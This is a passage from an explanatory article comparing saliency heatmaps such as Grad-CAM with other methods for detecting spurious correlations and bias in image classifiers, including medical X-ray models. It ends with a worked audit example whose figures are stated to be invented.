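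Confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, may also contribute. Heatmaps leave room for it because they highlight a region without explaining why. A doctor who suspects pneumonia in an 82-year-old might interpret a highlight on a rib as marking the lung behind it. The JAMA study can't distinguish confirmation bias from automation bias, or from clinicians not looking at the maps.

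Studies that ask people whether they like or trust an explanation can't detect confirmation bias, because a map that agrees with the viewer's beliefs will get a high rating. Such studies remain common. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether plain gradient maps gave them enough information to understand the model's decision and whether they trusted its classification. The 2026 review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. If the model were biased, high trust would be misplaced. Colin and colleagues' test avoids this problem because liking a map doesn't help people predict the model.

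People also differ in how they respond to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), adding explanations to a model's predictions did not significantly change clinicians' reliance on the model or their reported trust in it. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some of their estimates and less confident about others, while the rest hardly changed. An average can therefore hide a minority who use explanations critically.

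### Warnings and training

Most clinicians in the JAMA study did not know that models could be biased in this way, so warning them might help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments without heatmaps. Participants classified invented tissue samples by the colour of most of the cells, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They were less likely to follow its errors when told that it was wrong 20 per cent of the time than when told that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. But even with a warning, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who did not.

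The task was easy enough for participants to see the right answer for themselves, which is often not true of a chest X-ray. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 people, a warning about spurious signals did not change the median rating from those who saw heatmaps, perhaps because a general warning doesn't tell a viewer which highlighted feature to distrust. A more specific hint, such as "this model may be using age", would probably help more, but someone would have to suspect the bias already.

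There is less evidence on whether training helps. Chu and colleagues gave participants only a short guide to the maps and acknowledge that extensive training might have changed their results. They add that in earlier work on a different task, training did not improve people's performance when they could also see the model's predictions. The JAMA study suggests that clinicians may need more practice with explanations, or that text might work better than images.

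In Colin and colleagues' husky experiment, accuracy with Grad-CAM maps rose from 77.6 per cent in the first session to 85.7 per cent in the second. Accuracy without maps rose by a similar amount, from 55.7 to 66.2 per cent. The maps' advantage was already about 20 points in the first session, so practice is less likely to explain why those participants succeeded where the clinicians failed. A more plausible reason is that the participants were trying to understand a model, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

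Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested hiding doubtful predictions, rather than explaining them, with 259 clinicians. On cases where the model was mostly wrong, the clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent of the time when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician partly reversed this drop, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. The researchers also used known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and a new patient's diagnosis would not be known. After the JAMA study, Jabbour had recommended checking models for biased behaviour before clinicians use them.

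## Other ways of finding bias, compared with heatmaps

An inspector can check a model for bias without a heatmap, and a better heatmap would not be enough by itself. SHAP and Attri-Net did better than Grad-CAM on planted hospital tags, but they still give the inspector only one map per image and nothing to compare it with.

### Accuracy by subgroup

The simplest check is to sort the test images by label and by the suspected feature, then measure accuracy in each group. The waterbird task has four groups, including landbirds over water. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on this task with different degrees of bias. Accuracy in the worst group fell from 81 per cent when half the training birds had a matching background to 21 per cent when all of them did.

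Overall accuracy can hide such a failure. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* describes a network that detected blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network was right on 95.3 per cent of images overall but only 43.4 per cent in its worst group. The test set had 9,767 women without blond hair and 180 blond men, so errors on blond men barely affected the average.

This check requires a label for the suspected feature on every test image. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that such labels are rarely available and that the groups that matter most are often tiny. With 20 images in a group, an accuracy of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

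A gap between groups also doesn't show what caused it. Serianni and colleagues give three possible reasons for a model to fail on landbirds over water. The model may use the whole background, it may use one object in the background, such as a boat, or the photographs may show those birds in flight, which makes them smaller and harder to recognise. Heatmaps or image editing could help to choose between these explanations.

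### Editing the suspected feature

An inspector can test directly whether a model relies on a suspected feature by changing only that feature and running the same model again. Any change in the output must come from the edit. The test is direct because it doesn't require a rule for dividing the score among pixels. It also works for some signals that have no location, such as JPEG compression, which she can't point to on a heatmap but can change by recompressing the image.

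It is hard to edit one feature of an image without changing anything else. Covering a tag with a grey square removes the tag but adds a square, so researchers need a control, such as swapping random patches, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Another safeguard is to change the feature gradually. *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) describes making the blood vessels in retinal images increasingly twisted. In three examples, the predicted probability of diabetic retinopathy rose from below 0.17 to above 0.93. The researchers then used Grad-CAM to check that the classifiers were responding to the vessels and not to flaws in the edited images. The maps highlighted the twisted segments, but any flaw introduced while redrawing a vessel would be in the same place.

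Editing images by hand only tests features that somebody has thought of. A counterfactual explainer doesn't need a list of suspected features, because it searches for a realistic change to the image that switches the prediction. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls the result a true counterfactual if the change affects a legitimate feature and a false one if it affects a spurious feature. Someone still has to judge whether the changed feature is legitimate.

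### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Vision transformers allow a cleaner kind of removal. They can run with some of the image's patches, called tokens, missing, so nothing has to fill the hole. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used this to look for spurious signals in ImageNet. Their networks divide each image into 196 tokens. They removed one token at a time and recorded the fall in the model's confidence in the correct class:

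$$\Delta_k = p(\text{whole image}) - p(\text{image without token } k).$$

Kang and colleagues then divided the largest fall in confidence from removing a token outside a hand-drawn box around the object by the largest fall from removing one inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential token is outside the box. A second score uses the average falls instead. Suppose removing the four tokens inside the box one at a time lowers the confidence by 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02. Outside it, removing a token with a watermark lowers the confidence by 0.06, and removing any of the nine others has no effect. The first score is $0.06/0.04 = 1.5$, which flags the watermark. The second is $0.006/0.03 = 0.2$, which does not, because the nine other tokens lower the average. Kang and colleagues found the first score more useful, and it picked out ImageNet pictures in which the model relied on a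 watermark.

They compared their method with Grad-CAM. In a network trained with ordinary labels, removing the 20 tokens that their method ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 20 percentage points on average, against 11 points for Grad-CAM's top 20. In two networks that had first learned from unlabelled images, the falls were also about twice as large as Grad-CAM's. But the test favours their method, which ranks tokens by the effect of removing each one, so Grad-CAM could not do better if only one token were removed.

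The two methods often disagreed about which images looked suspicious. On correctly classified images, their scores had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.33 when based on the largest values and below 0.1 when based on averages. Grad-CAM is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing one token.

Removing single tokens, like covering an image one cell at a time, can miss a watermark that the model still recognises with one token gone. The box also only approximates the legitimate features. Among correctly classified images, the highest-scoring classes included ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars, which are so small that a model has to use their surroundings. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their scores against known spurious signals.

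### Combining heatmaps across a dataset

Averaging over many images can reveal a pattern that one heatmap can't. Serianni and colleagues' score, Attention-IoU, measures how much two maps overlap. It first rescales each map so that its values sum to 1, then computes

$$B(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_1(i,j)\, M_2(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{M_1(i,j) + M_2(i,j)}{2} \right)^2}.$$

Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. The maps $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ and $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ share one cell and score $\tfrac14 / \tfrac38 = \tfrac23$. One map is always a Grad-CAM map, and the other can be an outline of a feature or the Grad-CAM map for a second attribute, such as gender.

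On the waterbird task, the average overlap between the heatmap and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42 as the training data went from unbiased to completely biased. Worst-group accuracy fell by 74 per cent and the overlap by only 42 per cent, although Serianni and colleagues say that the overlap almost exactly mirrors the proportional fall in accuracy. Grad-CAM still did much better here than in Tong and Kagal's experiment. The background is easier to separate from a bird than a face is from a doctor, and the averages cover thousands of images and 20 models at each level of bias. The score still needs a baseline, because nobody could have known in advance that an unbiased model would score 0.72.

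CelebA was harder. For 17 facial attributes with outlines, the overlap was not strongly related to worst-group accuracy. Comparing each attribute's map with the map for "male" gave more interesting results:

- **Lipstick** had the highest overlap of all, at 0.94. Its maps highlighted the eyes, nose and hair as well as the mouth, which suggests that the model used gender to predict lipstick.
- **Eyeglasses** scored 0.86, although glasses were only weakly correlated with gender in the model's predictions. To investigate, Serianni and colleagues trained gender classifiers separately on people with and without glasses. When everyone wore glasses, the gender map moved to the mouth. They concluded that the model used different features for the two attributes, which happened to be in the same place.
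- **Blond hair** scored 0.72 and wavy hair 0.65, despite similar correlations with gender. When the researchers trained new models on data with weaker correlations, the score for wavy hair fell but the score for blond hair did not. They suspect that an unlabelled feature links blond hair to gender. Another possibility is that the maps highlighted eyebrows, which are legitimate evidence of hair colour.

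For the eyeglasses, the score alone would have been a false alarm, and finding that out required new models. The score also needs attribute labels or outlines, so it can be used to rank suspected features but not to find one that nobody has labelled.

Other ways of combining maps need fewer labels. Clustering the maps revealed the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but Delzer and Bender found that clustering worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, Dammu and Shah (2023) compared each Grad-CAM map with a second map meant to show only robust features, and flagged the image if the two differed. They flagged 35 to 40 per cent of the test images, but nobody checked how many were flagged correctly. If a spurious signal has no counterexamples in the data, the second map may show it too.

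### Tracing a prediction to the training images

A model sometimes misclassifies an image because a feature it relies on is missing. Bacha and George created such a case by taking a set of sheep and cow photographs and adding a red square to the bottom right corner of each sheep photograph. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on photographs without squares. The network had learned to associate the square with sheep, so it often classified sheep without one as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep and did not reveal the role of the missing square.

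Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training images. Their method first asks whether a training step on one image would also help with another:

$$S = \cos\big( \nabla_\theta L(\text{training image}),\; \nabla_\theta L(\text{test image}) \big),$$

where $L$ is the model's error on an image and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A positive $S$ means that a small step to reduce the error on the training image would reduce it on the test image too. A negative $S$ means that it would make the test image's error worse. After finding the most influential training images, the method computes the gradient of $S$ with respect to their pixels, which gives a heatmap of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential images were sheep with red squares, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

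They tested the idea again with a small network that classified dogs, ships and cars, adding a coloured patch to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training dogs. As the share rose, the network more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, so it had learned to rely on the patch. The heatmaps of the most harmful training images also had more of their highest values inside the patch. The network could still recognise dogs without the patch until almost every training dog had one, so testing it on ordinary images would have given little warning of the problem.

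The case against Grad-CAM is weaker, because Bacha and George report its map for only one misclassified image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model that had learned a marker as a shortcut. On images without the marker, the Grad-CAM map still peaked at the marker's usual position 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for plain gradients. The textbook attributes the better result to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. But averaging can also highlight cells that the model ignores, so the 92 per cent doesn't establish that the empty area affected those predictions. A viewer would also have to guess what was missing from that area, whereas a map of the training image shows the marker itself.

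Tracing predictions this way requires the training data, which an outside inspector may not have. The result is also another heatmap, so the inspector still has to recognise that the model shouldn't be using the highlighted feature.

### Searching the concepts a model has learned

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* uses the model's mistakes to look for unknown biases inside the network. It needs images with correct class labels, but it doesn't need labels for the bias. For each class, it cuts the images that the model assigns to that class into patches and separates the network's activations for those patches into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts. On the waterbird task, one concept might respond to birds and another to the sea.

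The method then changes each misclassified image's activations slightly, in the direction that would correct the error, and records which concepts switch on or off. A missed waterbird already has a waterbird's body, so if the correction switches on "sea", the model probably got it wrong because the usual background was absent. Correcting a landbird mistaken for a waterbird should switch "sea" off. A concept's bias score is the average of how often corrections add it to missed waterbirds and how often they remove it from landbirds mistaken for waterbirds. If these rates are 70 and 60 per cent, the concept scores 0.65, above the paper's threshold of 0.55.

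On the waterbird task, the images that most activated the concepts above this threshold consisted mostly of background. Suppressing these concepts in the trained model raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9 to 63.8 per cent, while suppressing the same number of random concepts resulted in 43.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the model relied on the concepts, because it comes from an intervention.

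The CelebA results were less clear. Suppression raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4 to 53.8 per cent, but the concepts were only weakly correlated with gender and seemed to represent the length and shape of hair. The paper suggests that gender is too spread out over the face for small patches to capture as one concept. The method might miss a scanner's effect on a whole image for the same reason. It also needs enough model mistakes to analyse, and a biased model may make few on data with the same bias.

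### Describing a bias in words

A description in words can identify a feature that a heatmap only locates. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs only the trained classifier. It adjusts a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that the classifier confidently assigns to a given class. A language model then captions 50 of these pictures and writes a report on what they have in common.

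Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on two classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many young men and older women. Raters gave the reports average scores of 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5. But they already knew about the bias in the data, so the scores don't show that a report would have revealed it.

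In a second, more convincing test, the researchers used the words DEXTER associated with each class to find groups of images on which a model might fail, then retrained the model to do well on those groups. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 91.3 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent after ordinary training. The search took about ten minutes per class.

DEXTER can miss anything that is missing from the generated pictures or their captions, such as compression traces. Carnemolla and colleagues did not test whether DEXTER detects bias better than Grad-CAM. In one of their user studies, people judged the generated pictures against heatmaps based on Grad-CAM.

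In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on handwritten digits in which every 5 was red and every 8 was green. No heatmap could show whether the classifier relied on colour or shape, because both were in the same place. The researchers replaced feature maps in CLIP's image encoder with similar ones from the classifier, then measured which captions the combined network matched to the images. Captions about colour fitted best for this classifier, while captions about shape fitted best for a second classifier trained on grey digits.

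The comparison with a second model strengthens the result, but someone has to supply the captions, and an inspector who writes one about colour already suspects a colour bias. The combined network also included only about a sixth of the classifier's feature maps. Koller and colleagues say their method is better than saliency maps when features overlap, but they report no results for saliency maps.

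### Who runs the comparisons

Most of this evidence comes from the people who devised the methods, who also chose the datasets and measures. Several used waterbirds or CelebA, where the bias is already well known. Delzer and Bender similarly complain that papers introducing methods for correcting bias usually compare them with only a few alternatives. They ran a broader comparison under harder conditions, with little data and very small groups. The most consistent method, which Bender had helped to devise, trains on counterfactual images.

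### A worked audit

An inspector can combine heatmaps with the more direct tests. Suppose an engineer receives a pneumonia classifier and has no particular bias in mind. She computes Grad-CAM maps for 200 X-rays that the model labels as pneumonia, and 44 of the maps are hottest in the lower left corner, over a hospital tag (these figures are invented). She can now hypothesize that the model treats the tag as evidence of pneumonia.

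First she counts the tags in the training data. They appear on 60 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia and 10 per cent of the healthy ones, so the model could have learned to associate the tags with pneumonia.

Next she adds the tag to healthy X-rays and covers it on X-rays with pneumonia. She makes both edits because either one alone could miss the model's reliance on the tag, as in the earlier example of the tag and the lung shadow. As a control, she adds a blank label of the same size to the same corner.

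Finally, she takes the same X-rays and adds tags to some and covers tags on others until half the images in each class have one. She trains a comparison model on these edited X-rays and repeats every test on both models.

| Test | Original model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Maps hottest over the tag, out of 200 | 44 | 36 |
| Healthy X-rays that switch to pneumonia when she adds the tag, out of 400 | 120 | 10 |
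| Healthy X-rays that switch when she adds a blank label, out of 400 | 8 | 8 |
| Pneumonia X-rays that switch to healthy when she covers the tag, out of 200 | 36 | 5 |
| Pneumonia cases found among patients without a tag | 70% | 84% |

The edits distinguish the models, but the heatmaps hardly do, since chance could easily produce a difference of 44 to 36. Adding the tag switches 30 per cent of the original model's healthy predictions, while adding a blank label switches 2 per cent, so the model is responding to the tag itself. This is harmful because the original model misses more cases when the tag is absent (last row).

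If adding and covering the tag had changed nothing, she would have rejected her hypothesis, but the model could still have been relying on something else in that corner. A heatmap can highlight a tag because of the collarbone beside it, so she would have edited that area next. Even without retraining the model, she could have used the edits and the blank label to show that it relied on the tag.

The comparison model also needs an audit, because it may have learned another shortcut in place of the tag, as Hill and colleagues' knee X-ray networks did.
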